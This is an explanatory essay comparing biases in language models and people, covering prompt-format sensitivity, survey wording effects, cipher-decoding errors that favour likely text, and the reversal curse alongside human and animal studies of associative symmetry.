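The average score can also stay steady when many individual answers change. Hua and colleagues had people check a sample of the answers, and the 12 answers to a question were all right or all wrong for only 73 per cent of the questions. On a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 52 per cent. The models always picked their most probable token, so random word choice cannot explain the differences. Whether the model was right therefore depended on the template in more than a quarter of cases, though the gains and losses mostly cancelled out.

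(Using a model as the judge brings its own problem. *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that a judge can give different verdicts when its instructions change in wording, and even when they don't. The human check is the more reliable part of Hua's evidence.)

Formatting can have an effect inside the model even when the answer stays the same. In a case from *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), a model correctly answered D whether the prompt used "Answer" or "ANSWER". But the change in capitalization altered how much combinations of words contributed to that answer, and some combinations switched from supporting it to opposing it.

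### Survey questions that move people and misspellings that should not

People also answer differently when a question changes, so the question is whether the same changes affect both people and models. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared the two most directly in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*. They took opinion questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and altered them in five ways that earlier research had found to change people's answers. They also made versions with misspellings, which they expected people to ignore. Altogether they had 2,578 pairs of questions, and they asked each of nine models every question 50 times.

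The table gives the average shift in percentage points for four of the models. A positive number is a shift in the same direction as people's, and an asterisk marks a shift too small to distinguish from chance. The chat model is Llama 2 7B after further training, some of it on human feedback.

| Change to the question | Usual effect on people | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B chat | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
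|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wouldn't you agree that…" | They agree more | 1.9 | 1.1* | 7.3 | 5.5 |
| "Forbid" instead of "allow" | They say no to allowing more than yes to forbidding | −60.4 | −7.1* | −42.2 | 25.3 |
| Options in reverse order | They favour the top of the list | 24.9 | −9.8 | 5.1 | −2.7* |
| "Don't know" added | Fewer choose the middle option | 4.3 | −1.3* | 2.4 | −11.9 |
| Middle option removed | More choose the mild options | 1.1* | 20.1 | 12.2 | 25.0 |

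No model followed the human pattern on all five. Llama 2 70B came closest, with four. People are also less affected by wording when they are sure of their opinion, but seven of the nine models showed no such link.

All nine models reacted to at least some of the misspellings. The strongest reaction in questions with two options came from GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the letters inside words were out of order, as in "pvarite citziens", it chose the first option 28.7 points less often. That is about five times its reaction to "Wouldn't you agree".

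Feedback training generally made models less sensitive to the changes that affect people's answers and more sensitive to misspellings. The main exception was removing the middle option, which had a larger effect on most of the feedback-trained models. Across the 29 cases where both a Llama 2 model and its chat version clearly reacted to a misspelling, the chat version's reaction was on average 81 per cent larger, and it was the stronger of the two in 23 cases. Misspellings may have a larger effect after feedback training because the training makes a model give nearly the same answer every time, so when its most common answer changes, most of the 50 answers change together.

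The word "forbid" probably did not cause the huge negative scores. Tjuatja and colleagues took the share of models' answers that said no to allowing something and subtracted the share that said yes to forbidding it. "Yes" was always option A and "No" option B, so a model that always answered A would score −100. The original Llama 2 models may have leaned towards A or towards "Yes". If so, the chat version scored −7.1 because it lost that lean, and the score is little evidence of whether the model became less human in its attitude to forbidding things.

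Another limitation is that Tjuatja and colleagues tested no people. They took the direction of each effect from earlier surveys, and the claim that people ignore misspellings from Graham Rawlinson's research on letter position. Rawlinson studied how people recognise words with their letters out of order, not whether people answer a survey differently when it is badly misspelled. It would be surprising if scrambled letters shifted people's answers by 28 points, but the study does not rule out a smaller effect.

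### Which changes carry meaning

Most wording changes that affect people's answers carry some meaning. "Wouldn't you agree" signals what the interviewer expects, and "forbid" sounds harsher than "not allow". Adding a middle option suggests it is normal to have no strong view. People who respond to these hints may be poor survey subjects, but they are still responding to something the question conveys.

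Answer format also affects people's responses, as survey researchers have known for decades. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, found large format effects in three small models. One item describes a girl who finds her maths class too easy and a boy who is afraid of failing. Asked to choose who was bad at maths, Gemma 3 12B chose "Undetermined". Asked to rate the statement that the boy was bad at maths, it strongly disagreed. When the question came with no options, it answered "The boy". People may be more consistent on such an easy question, but the study compared models with people only on opinion questions.

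Colons, double spaces and scrambled letters carry no information about the question, so they are a better place to look for a bias that people do not share. The closest human equivalent may be a change of font. In 2007 Adam Alter and colleagues reported that people solved more trick questions when the print was hard to read. Andrew Meyer and colleagues later pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect. This is some evidence that people give the same answers when a question's appearance changes, although it covers only one kind of change and one kind of question.

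Intuition is an unreliable guide to how people would respond in the remaining cases. Tjuatja and colleagues cite Albert Webson and Ellie Pavlick, who found that models did surprisingly well with irrelevant or misleading instructions. Webson and Pavlick had assumed that people would not, but their tests on people showed otherwise.

Next-token training should make models somewhat sensitive to formatting, because even formatting that means nothing to a person could help predict text. Documents full of typing errors continue differently from carefully edited ones, and headings in capitals are more common in some kinds of document than in others. But if models had learned such regularities, those trained on similar text should do well and badly with roughly the same formats, and in 2023 they mostly did not. Much of the sensitivity looks more like a failure to learn that two inputs are equivalent.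 People have less to learn here because they see the same letters in "Answer:" and "ANSWER:", while a model starts training with the two as unrelated numbers.

For newer models, a difference from people would show in how many individual answers change between versions of a question that mean the same thing, and no longer in the average score. These studies did not test people on the same 12 templates, and people guessing at hard science questions would presumably change some of their answers too.

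## Doing worse when the right answer is an unlikely string

Researchers found the biases towards letters and formats by trial and error, then looked for causes. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) instead started by asking what mistakes a system should make if it was trained mostly to predict internet text, then tested models for those mistakes. Their main prediction was that a model would do worse when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text, even on mechanical tasks where likelihood is irrelevant.

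### Predicting errors from training

The method uses the task a system learned, the data it learned from, and the machinery it learned with to guess what will go wrong when people use the system for something else. McCoy and colleagues compare these failures to back pain. The mammalian body evolved for walking on four legs, so people get sore backs from walking on two.

For a language model, the task is predicting the next token, the data is mostly internet text, and the machinery is a neural network, which learns statistical patterns. Any leftover from training should therefore be a sensitivity to how common things are in text. Bayes' rule shows how this could affect an answer:

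P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

P(output) is how likely the answer is as a piece of text, whatever the question. P(input | output) is how well the answer fits the question. (Zheng's correction for letter bias also multiplies a prior by the evidence.) On a mechanical task only one answer fits, so P(input | output) should be zero for every other answer and P(output) should make no difference. But a neural network's estimates are rarely perfect, so several wrong answers keep a small probability, and the more common ones gain from their higher P(output).

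A model should also do worse on a rare task, because it has had less training on it and so estimates less accurately how well an answer fits. McCoy and colleagues expected rare inputs to hurt performance less, since neural networks usually handle new examples that resemble old ones.

### The cipher experiment

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, and starts again at A after Z. The most common one online is rot-13, with a shift of 13, which people in puzzle forums use to hide hints. To decode a message, one moves each letter back 13 places:

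| Coded | F | g | n | l | u | r | e | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoded | S | t | a | y | h | e | r | e |

Decoding a message takes the same procedure whatever the message says. McCoy and colleagues took ordinary sentences from a news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They swapped in less likely words to get sentences like "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?", then shuffled those words into "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Given encoded versions, a June 2023 version of GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the ordinary sentences and 13 per cent of the shuffled ones.

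The wrong answers fit the explanation too. In one message, some names "were chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed". In rot-13 these words are "punagrq" and "punatrq", which differ by one letter. As an invented example, suppose the coded letters favour "chanted" by 20 to 1, but "changed" is 50 times more likely in such a sentence. Then the overall odds favour "changed" by 50 ÷ 20, or 2.5 to 1. On messages built this way, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both gave the more likely sentence more often than the right one.

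The frequency of the cipher mattered even more. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common in internet text, and GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages correctly for each of them, but less than 3 per cent for every other shift. Difficulty can't explain this, since a shift of 2 is no harder than a shift of 3. When GPT-4 could decode almost none of a message, it sometimes produced a famous quotation. For example, it decoded a message about a university professor, written with a shift of 10, as "To be or not to be".

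### The other tasks

The full study covered 11 tasks and five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. These are some of GPT-4's results:

| Task | What varied | Common case | Rare case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | The answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | The answer | 97% | 53% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | The answer | 83% | 2% |
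| Encode a sentence in rot-13 | The input | 21% | 11% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | The version of the task | 42% | 23% |

Pig Latin is a children's code in which "frog" becomes "ogfray". Its versions differ only in the syllable they add to words that begin with a vowel, so that "and" becomes "andway" in one and "andhay" in another. Because the steps are nearly identical, comparing the versions is a good way to test whether models do better on more common tasks. Arithmetic gave a similar result. Three of the models applied the formula (9/5)x + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, much more accurately than (7/5)x + 31, which has no particular use.

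As expected, the probability of the input usually made little difference. The clear exception was the task of giving a public figure's birthday. Nobody can work out a birthday from a name, so the person had to have appeared in the model's training data.

Some of Claude 3's results did not fit the pattern. It decoded some rare shifts well, and its accuracy at forming acronyms did not clearly depend on how likely the answer was. Gemini 1.0 decoded no messages at all, so its cipher results are not evidence either way. Tokenization is probably not the main cause, since the models passed a spelling test and two of the tasks in the table involve only rearranging whole words.

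### When the model writes out its steps

The models in the earlier experiments mostly answered without writing out any steps. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, had GPT-4 decode single words one letter at a time and write down each step. Its accuracy still ranged from 26 per cent for the least likely words, nonsense strings such as "xcbrouw", to 70 per cent for the most likely, such as "mariner". All the words were seven letters and two tokens long.

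But GPT-4 was nearly perfect when the same task used numbers instead of letters, so it could do the arithmetic. Its accuracy on letters fell as the shift grew, as one would expect if each step carried some risk of error, but rose sharply at a shift of 13. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that the model did follow the steps, though unreliably, and that it also relied on memory and favoured likely words.

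Training a model to reason reduces the effect. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated part of the original study on a preview of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The gap in accuracy between common and rare tasks mostly closed. For example, o1 scored 100 per cent when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9 per cent when using the second letters, a much rarer task.

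But o1 used far more tokens on the second-letter version, and the gap returned on harder problems. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was clearly better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. The probability of the answer also still mattered a good deal. Accuracy on rot-13 ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely messages to 92 per cent for the most likely.

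Reasoning may also let probability interfere in a new way, because a model that checks its answer can reject it for looking odd. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) gave models ciphers that decode to nonsense words. The reasoning model QwQ-32B often flagged its answers as possibly wrong because they were not English, and ran out of space before settling on one. DeepSeek-R1 also flagged its answer on the single message that Musawi and Lu tried, but its final answer was correct.

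Common tasks are not always easier, though. In *CipherBank*, a test by Li, Pei and colleagues (2025), models had to work out a cipher from three examples. The full version of o1 decoded 79 per cent of messages in Atbash, which swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on, but 60 per cent of messages in rot-13, which is probably more common.

### Rare tasks and odd spellings in 2026

In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) used a harder task than ciphers, giving five models 80 short programming problems. The best models solved all of them in Python, but no model solved more than about 11 per cent in any of five obscure languages. Python has over 300 times as many public projects as Brainfuck, one of the five. But the test doesn't isolate the effect of rarity, because the inventors of these languages made them awkward on purpose. Brainfuck has only eight commands, and human programmers find it hard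 too.

When models could run and correct their code, most of the gap disappeared for the strongest. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) report in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* that GPT-5.4 solved 99.7 per cent of the problems in four of the languages, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9 per cent. In Brainfuck, they often wrote a Python program that produced the Brainfuck code. When the researchers forbade this, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 problems out of 80 to 29, and Opus from 64 to 27. So these models can solve some problems directly in a rare language, but they solve many more when they can use a common language to generate the code.

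Models also favour likely answers when they read text in pictures. For *When VLMs Trust Context*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) made 781 images with a misspelled word in a fitting scene, such as a sign reading "dolphiin" next to a dolphin. They asked 15 models to return only the text in a red box. Every model sometimes gave the correct spelling instead of the printed one, at rates from 8 to 59 per cent. GPT-5.5 did so 19 per cent of the time when the print was clear and 40 per cent when it was blurred. This fits Bayes' rule, under which the expected word counts for more when the evidence from the letters is weaker. Covering the rest of the picture cut GPT-5.2's rate from 30 to 11 per cent, so in many cases the model could read the letters.

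Reasoning did not help here. In the two smaller sizes of Qwen3-VL, the reasoning version corrected the spelling much more often than the non-reasoning version, and in the largest size there was no real difference. The smallest reasoning version first read "uher", but after reasoning about whether that was right, it answered "usher".

The rates depend a lot on the material. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, scrambled the inner letters of some words in full pages of text. Gemini 3 Flash never restored the original word, although it had corrected 11 per cent of the misspelled signs. A specialised document reader, olmOCR-2, restored 59 per cent. Traditional text-recognition programs, which read character by character, restored none.

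Familiar puzzles have a similar effect. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports that leading models solved well-known puzzles almost perfectly but did much worse after small changes that made the puzzles easier. In an example from *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025), the problem states that a pair of rabbits is permanently infertile. A reasoning model reinterpreted "permanently" as "temporarily" and calculated the growing population of the classic Fibonacci puzzle.

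Some failures with strange text resemble this bias but have a different cause. GPT-5.5 and other recent models make mistakes when they copy certain long strings. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) attributes these mistakes to repetition within the strings, which makes it easy for a model to lose its place. People also lose their place when they copy long rows of zeros and ones.

### Would a person with pen and paper do the same?

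McCoy and colleagues did not test people, and say only that they suspect people are less sensitive to probability than language models are. People certainly show part of the effect. They read likely words faster than unlikely ones, and proofreaders miss misspellings in words they expect. Many people who hear the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. This mistake is quite close to the one about the rabbits.

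Even o1's extra effort on rare tasks has a loose human parallel. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared the time people took to find the best explanation for something with the number of tokens models used on the same problems. For one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation was about 0.3.

But none of these is a mechanical task done with plenty of time. A person decoding a cipher can write out the alphabet with the shifted alphabet underneath, then look up each letter. Looking up "chanted" is no harder than looking up "changed", and rot-12 only needs a different second row. It would be surprising if such a person decoded only half as many unlikely messages as likely ones.

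The effect in people might not be zero. Someone who makes a slip in an ordinary sentence will probably fix it because the result isn't a word, but a slip in a nonsense string goes unnoticed. A person in a hurry might also decode the first four letters of "chanted" and guess the rest. These are guesses, but the experiment would be cheap to run.

GPT-4 without written steps is more like a person decoding a sentence in their head, and most people would do badly at that whatever the sentence. A reasoning model is closer to a person decoding it on paper. The gap between 47 and 92 per cent in o1 is therefore better evidence of a difference from people than the more famous gap in GPT-4, although o1 is a 2024 model.

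This evidence suggests that people and models differ only in degree. Expectations influence both, but people can largely avoid this influence by following a procedure, and models up to o1 did this less reliably. Models can also avoid it by writing a program. When Musawi and Lu asked GPT-4o for code to solve their ciphers, the code was right every time, for both nonsense and English, even though the model's own answers were often wrong.

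### A distinct type of system

McCoy and colleagues conclude that researchers should evaluate language models as a distinct type of system, not as if they were people. Part of their argument is that psychologists designed most of their tests to catch human mistakes, so these tests may miss errors that only models make. For example, nobody testing a person on rot-13 would think to check whether the message was a likely sentence. McCoy and colleagues recommend working out a model's tendencies from its training before asking which of them people share.

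This is good advice, and the main evidence for it is that the predictions came before the results and mostly held. It is less clear that models are a distinct type in any deeper sense. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that any system that models text would probably be sensitive to how likely a word sequence is, and that predicting words likely plays some role in human thought. Bayes' rule would describe a person who misreads "chanted" as the more common word "changed" as well as it describes GPT-4.

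The argument from training also predicts humanlike biases. People write stereotypes and believable conclusions more often than their opposites, so a model that favours likely text should favour those too. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, used one method to measure both kinds of bias in three small models. They showed the models random letters and asked which shift had produced them. No answer was better than any other, but each model favoured certain shifts. They also asked questions about people without giving enough information to answer them, and some of the models favoured social stereotypes.

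A humanlike bias that a model learns from text is weak evidence of shared cognition. But it isn't evidence against shared cognition either, since some human biases may also come from how often people encounter things.

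## Learning that A is B without learning that B is A

Next-token prediction trains a model to predict later words from earlier ones, but not the reverse. As a result, a model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer questions that need "B is A", a failure known as the reversal curse. Anyone who has just read that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can say who the first woman in space was, so this looks like an error that people do not make.

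### Invented composers and real parents

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested models on facts about invented people, which no model could have seen before. One fact was that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. For 30 of the facts, every training sentence gave the description before the name, and for another 30, the name came first. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on these sentences, meaning that they trained the finished model a little further on them, and then asked it about each fact in both directions.

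| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

(The 50 per cent is low partly because the model had to reproduce a whole description exactly, which is harder than reproducing a name.)

Berglund and colleagues also tested whether the right name had become more likely without becoming the most likely, which a score near zero would not reveal. In 12 training runs, with four sizes of GPT-3, the right name was no more probable after its description than a random name from the set.

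They also tried to help the models. They added facts that appeared in both orders, so that a model could learn that such facts are reversible. They used more wordings and more facts, up to 40,000 sentences, and repeated the test on a Llama model. None of these changes helped. The models had the same problem with instructions. Llama models that had learned instructions of the form "Answer this question with that answer" gave the right answer more than 80 per cent of the time. When the instructions put the answer before the question, the models were right less than 7 per cent of the time.

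In the best-known result, which concerns real people, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's mother or father 79 per cent of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When asked ten times to name a child of each parent, it gave the celebrity's name at least once for only 33 per cent of the pairs. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

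The gap is larger than the two percentages suggest, because the 33 per cent covers only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the other direction. But it is weaker evidence than the results with invented facts. Berglund and colleagues did not know which orders GPT-4 had seen in training, and OpenAI may have trained it to avoid giving information about private individuals, although Llama models without such training showed a similar gap. Questions about obscure people are also harder to answer. A film fan who knows Tom Cruise's mother's name might well hesitate if asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was.

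### The same fact in the prompt

Models can reliably reverse a fact when it is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues showed GPT-3 three solved examples, then gave it each invented fact in one order and asked for it in the other. The smallest version, with 350 million weights, was right at least 96 per cent of the time, and the larger ones were always right.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made the comparison more exact by giving the same model the same sentences both in its prompt and through fine-tuning. When Gemini 1.5 Flash had all the sentences about invented celebrities in its prompt, it almost always picked the right name out of four. After fine-tuning on those sentences, it was almost always wrong. Random guessing would have been right about a quarter of the time. The fine-tuned model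 did worse because it preferred names that had come after a description in training, whatever the question was.

So the models can reverse a statement when it is in the prompt, and the failure comes from how they store or look up facts in their weights. The reversal curse is therefore quite different from a failure of logic. A person would have to be very confused to read "Tereshkova was the first woman in space" and be unable to conclude that "the first woman in space was Tereshkova", but no model in these experiments failed in that way.

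### What training changes and what it leaves alone

Write A for "Uriah Hawthorne" and B for "the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". When a model trains on the sentence "A is B", the algorithm adjusts its weights to reduce a quantity called the loss. Leaving out the word "is", the loss is

loss = −log P(A) − log P(B | A)

Reducing it makes the name more likely at the start of a text, and the description more likely after the name. Answering a question about the description depends on P(A | B), the probability of the name given the description. This probability does not appear in the formula, so the training step does not directly raise it. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the step changes the model's internal representation of Hawthorne to include something about the music, but leaves its representation of the music unchanged.

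The model does have the information in a sense. To find out who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, somebody could ask the model about every name in turn and pick the one for which it gives this title the highest probability. But a model answering a direct question doesn't run through the names like that.

Berglund and colleagues cite work by Roger Grosse and others suggesting that the effect also occurs in a model's original training, which is not much like fine-tuning on a few thousand sentences. Grosse's team estimated how much individual texts from the original training had influenced a model's answers. When the model was given A and had to produce B, texts with A before B had far more influence than texts with B before A. Likewise, examples of translation from Mandarin to English had little influence on how the model translated English into Mandarin.

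The formula for the loss cannot be the whole explanation, though. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trained small networks from scratch on made-up facts about pairs of people, such as who is whose wife. Many facts appeared in both directions, so the networks could learn that "wife" reverses to "husband". The rest appeared in only one direction, and the test was whether the networks could reverse those. In one version of the experiment, each person was a single symbol with its own internal representation. The networks still trained only on predicting the second person from the first, but they learned to reverse facts well. On a measure that averages 1 ÷ (rank of the right answer), and so equals 1 when the right answer always comes first, they scored between 0.81 and 0.98. (They trained for three million steps, and these are the best scores along the way, so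 they show what such a network can do and not what it does readily.)

Then Wang and Sun gave each person a two-token name, like a first name and a surname. The networks now had to read and write names, as a language model does, and their accuracy at reversal was 0.0 per cent.

Next-token training therefore does not make reversal impossible. Wang and Sun trace the failure to the binding problem, an old question in brain science about how a brain or network joins scattered pieces of information into a single thing. They suggest models fail at this in two ways.

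One possible explanation is that a model recognises a name in its early layers and prepares to write one in its late layers, and may never learn that "Hawthorne" refers to the same person in both. It then couldn't use what it learned about Hawthorne in one set of layers when processing his name in the other.

The other is that names overlap. Two people called Mary produce similar activity in the network, so a training step meant to change what the model stores about one of them also changes what it stores about the other. If a and b are the representations of the two people, a training step changes a by roughly

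Δa = −η‖α‖² g_a − η(α·β) g_b

Here α and β are the activity patterns that the two names produce, and η is the step size. The gradients g_a and g_b give the direction of the correction each representation needs. The first term is the correction meant for a. The second is spillover from b, which is zero only if the two patterns do not overlap.

To test these ideas, Wang and Sun built networks that predict the representation of the next person instead of the tokens of the name. These networks could reverse many facts that they had seen in only one direction. They did worse as more people shared each part of a name, as the spillover account predicts, and when 20 people shared each part, the deeper networks' scores fell almost to zero. Adding a layer that kept similar names apart helped a lot. These results are good evidence about the cause, but developers can't yet build the design into a chatbot,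 because it only works if they know in advance where in the network the representation of a person will form.

### Practice at going backwards

A more practical remedy is to train models in both directions. In 2024, Olga Golovneva and colleagues proposed reverse training, which adds copies of the training text with its segments in reverse order. Lampinen and colleagues had a model write out what follows from each training sentence, including its reversal, then fine-tuned on both the inferences and the original sentences. On the invented celebrities, this worked about as well as putting the facts in the prompt.

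Another method is masked training, in which the model is given a sentence with some words hidden and has to fill them in. If the name is hidden, the model has to predict A from B. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared two kinds of masked training. In one, the model can use the words on both sides of the gap, as in BERT, a language model from 2018. In the other, an autoregressive model is given the sentence with gaps and then predicts the complete sentence from left to right. They used BERT and Gemma-3 4B, a small open model from Google, for the nonsense words and the celebrities, and trained networks from scratch for the simple symbols. With ordinary next-token training, reversal accuracy was close to zero on every set of facts.

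| Facts | Masking, both sides visible | Masking, autoregressive model | Either kind, name never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column shows results from a version of the experiment in which the researchers hid other parts of the sentence but never A, the answer to the reversed question. Accuracy fell to 0 per cent on all three sets. Masking therefore helps a model reverse facts only when it trains the model to predict A from B, which the ordinary loss does not do.

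Coda-Forno and colleagues then asked whether a model that can answer in both directions has stored one fact or two. They found that the model's internal activity just before it answered a forward question was far from its activity just before it answered the reverse. They also tested whether the step from a fact to its reverse had a recognisable direction, as it might if the model had a general way of reversing facts. With the autoregressive model, a simple classifier could not tell this step from a step to an unrelated fact. They conclude that the model probably stores a fact and its reverse separately.

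This evidence is suggestive at best. The classifier could find only linear patterns, as Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge, and the distances are averages over 20 facts. We should also expect some distance because the model is about to write B in one case and A in the other. Still, if the researchers are right, a model can pass a reversal test without having anything like a single memory that Hawthorne and the composer are the same man.

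### Chatbots in 2026

GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its score of 33 per cent may not reflect how current chatbots perform. But the underlying problem was still present in Gemma-3, a 2025 model, which scored close to zero after ordinary next-token training on facts stated in only one direction. Several things hide this problem from users.

Berglund and colleagues point out that a large training set usually contains an important fact many times and in both orders. Their own example, asking who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, is probably no longer a useful test, because so many articles about the reversal curse give the answer. A chatbot that searches the web can also find a sentence stating the fact and add it to the prompt, where the model can easily reverse it.

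Related facts also help. After Lampinen and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini on made-up animals and objects whose properties fitted together like those of real ones, it reversed some facts correctly more often than chance. They explain that a model may get from "birds include eagles" to "eagles are a type of bird", for example, because it has also learned that eagles have wings. This is closer to an educated guess than to reversing the sentence, but it would give the right answer about many familiar things.

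The reversal curse should therefore matter most for obscure facts that appear in the training text in only one order and that the chatbot does not look up.

### Whether people learn links in both directions

Psychologists have for decades studied a similar ability in people called associative symmetry, which means learning a link from A to B and then using it from B to A without further training. In experiments from the 1950s and 1960s, people who had learned pairs of words in a fixed order could often recall the first word when they saw the second. Later studies replaced the words with meaningless shapes, and most researchers came to believe that people do this easily and other animals hardly at all.

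Thomas Chartier and Joël Fagot reviewed 37 of the human studies in 2022 and found faults in nearly all of them, so the evidence was weaker than it had seemed. *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training* (Navarro and Wasserman, 2025) describes two main kinds of fault. In many studies both items were on the screen at once, so participants could have learned the link in both directions from the start. In others the instructions told people that the items "go together", or used similar language that implies that the link runs both ways.

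Navarro and Wasserman designed their experiments to avoid both problems. Participants saw a picture in the middle of the screen and learned by trial and error which of two others to choose. Suppose the right choice for a blob is stripes, and the right choice for stripes is a star. When the stripes are in the middle and the options are the star and the blob, anyone who has also learned the link from blob to stripes backwards will be tempted to choose the blob, which is wrong. The researchers called these conflict trials and compared them with trials in which the wrong option had no such link.

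Twenty adults who had never seen a reversible pair were right on 71 per cent of the ordinary trials but only 54 per cent of the conflict trials. In a second experiment, the first picture disappeared a second before the other two appeared, and the figures were 75 and 58 per cent. Of the 40 people in the two experiments, 37 did better on the ordinary trials. Four pigeons in an earlier version of the experiment showed no such difference.

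In this experiment, treating the links as symmetric was a mistake. Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy, and they would have earned it more easily by learning each link in one direction only, so they were probably not reversing the links on purpose. The reversal curse can therefore also be described as a human bias that models lack. "A is B" does imply "B is A", but most links in the world are not like that. Strong winds uproot trees, for example, but an uprooted tree is no reason to expect wind. A learner that reverses every link will therefore often be wrong about causes, even though it will be right about identities.

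Symmetry in people also seems to depend on the details of the test. *Questioning robustness of a human proto-symbolic capacity*, a study of 165 adults, found symmetry with the standard procedure, but much weaker evidence for it after small changes to that procedure.

### Brain scans and baboons

Choosing a picture is an indirect sign of what a subject has learned, particularly when the subject is an animal that may not understand what the experimenter wants. *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference* (van Kerkoerle, Pape and colleagues, 2025) instead looked for signs of surprise in brain scans of 55 people and four macaque monkeys. For three days, each subject watched objects paired with made-up words, always in the same order. In the scanner, a few pairs wrongly matched an object with another object's word. A few others came in reverse order, and half of those were also wrong. If a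 subject's brain responds more strongly to wrong pairs than to right ones, the subject has learned the pairs, and if this also happens with reversed pairs, the subject has learned them in both directions.

People's brains responded more strongly to wrong pairs in both orders, with no detectable difference between the orders. The monkeys needed far more training, about 960 further showings of each pair, and then reacted to wrong pairs only in the order they had learned. To make the task easier, the researchers replaced the words with abstract shapes and linked some objects to larger rewards. The monkeys then learned the pairs in three days, but still in only one direction. After people did this version of the task, they rated the correct reversed pairs as almost as familiar as the pairs they had studied, although they had rarely seen the reversed ones.

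The study tested only four monkeys, and its human adults had spent their lives using words and other symbols that work in both directions. van Kerkoerle and colleagues respond to the second concern by citing an earlier study from their laboratory, in which infants of four to five months also showed surprise in the untrained direction. They acknowledge that other animals, including a sea lion and a beluga whale, have occasionally passed tests of symmetry.

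*Simultaneous learning of directional and non-directional stimulus relations in baboons* (Chartier and Fagot, 2022) provides the strongest evidence that animals trained in only one direction can also learn the backward link. The researchers taught 20 baboons two pairs of shapes and then reversed them. On the first reversed trial of the pair each animal had learned better, before any feedback, 17 of the 20 chose correctly. Over the first 20 such trials, the baboons were right 66 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent at the end of training. When the reversal instead broke up the old pairs, they did worse than chance, as though the backward link were misleading them. For the pair they had learned less well, there was no clear effect either way.

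Chartier and Fagot propose that people and baboons both form two links at once, one recording that A comes before B and the other only that A and B go together. If so, people may store two entries for each pair, as models appear to, though the entries are of different kinds. Storing the two directions separately would then not by itself make a model unlike a person. Ordinary next-token training seems to leave out the link without a direction.

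People also have trouble going backwards. Most recite the alphabet or a poem much more slowly in reverse. Berglund and colleagues cite experiments in which people found it harder to recall lists backwards, and a claim that the two directions depend on different mechanisms. But the alphabet is a sequence of 26 items that people nearly always meet in one order, not a fact about one thing. Berglund and colleagues know of no effect in people as stark as GPT-3's, which learned a fact almost perfectly in one direction and not at all in the other.

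### Memory for facts and memory for events

The comparison may still be unfair to the models. Someone who reads that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*, and then has to say who composed it, can usually remember reading the sentence and get the answer from that memory. Psychologists call memory of particular events episodic memory, and it seems to depend partly on the hippocampus. A fact that a person recalls in this way is more like a fact in a model's prompt than a fact in its weights, and models reverse facts in the prompt almost perfectly.

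Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) develop this idea in *Latent learning*, a title taken from experiments of the 1920s and later in which rats explored a maze when they were neither hungry nor thirsty. The rats ignored the food and water, but when they were later hungry or thirsty they went straight to the right place, so they had learned something that was of no use to them at the time. Lampinen and colleagues argue that training a network's weights mostly fails to produce this kind of learning, because it stores information in a form that suits the task at hand, and that the reversal curse is one example of this failure.

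Researchers trained small models from scratch on 20,000 facts and on the reversals of 19,800 of them. The models got almost none of the remaining 200 reversals right. The researchers then gave another set of models a substitute for episodic memory. Before each question, they put a few training documents into the prompt, including at least one that contained the relevant fact. These models got most of the 200 right. Irrelevant documents did not produce this improvement, so it came from the relevant fact and not from the longer prompt.

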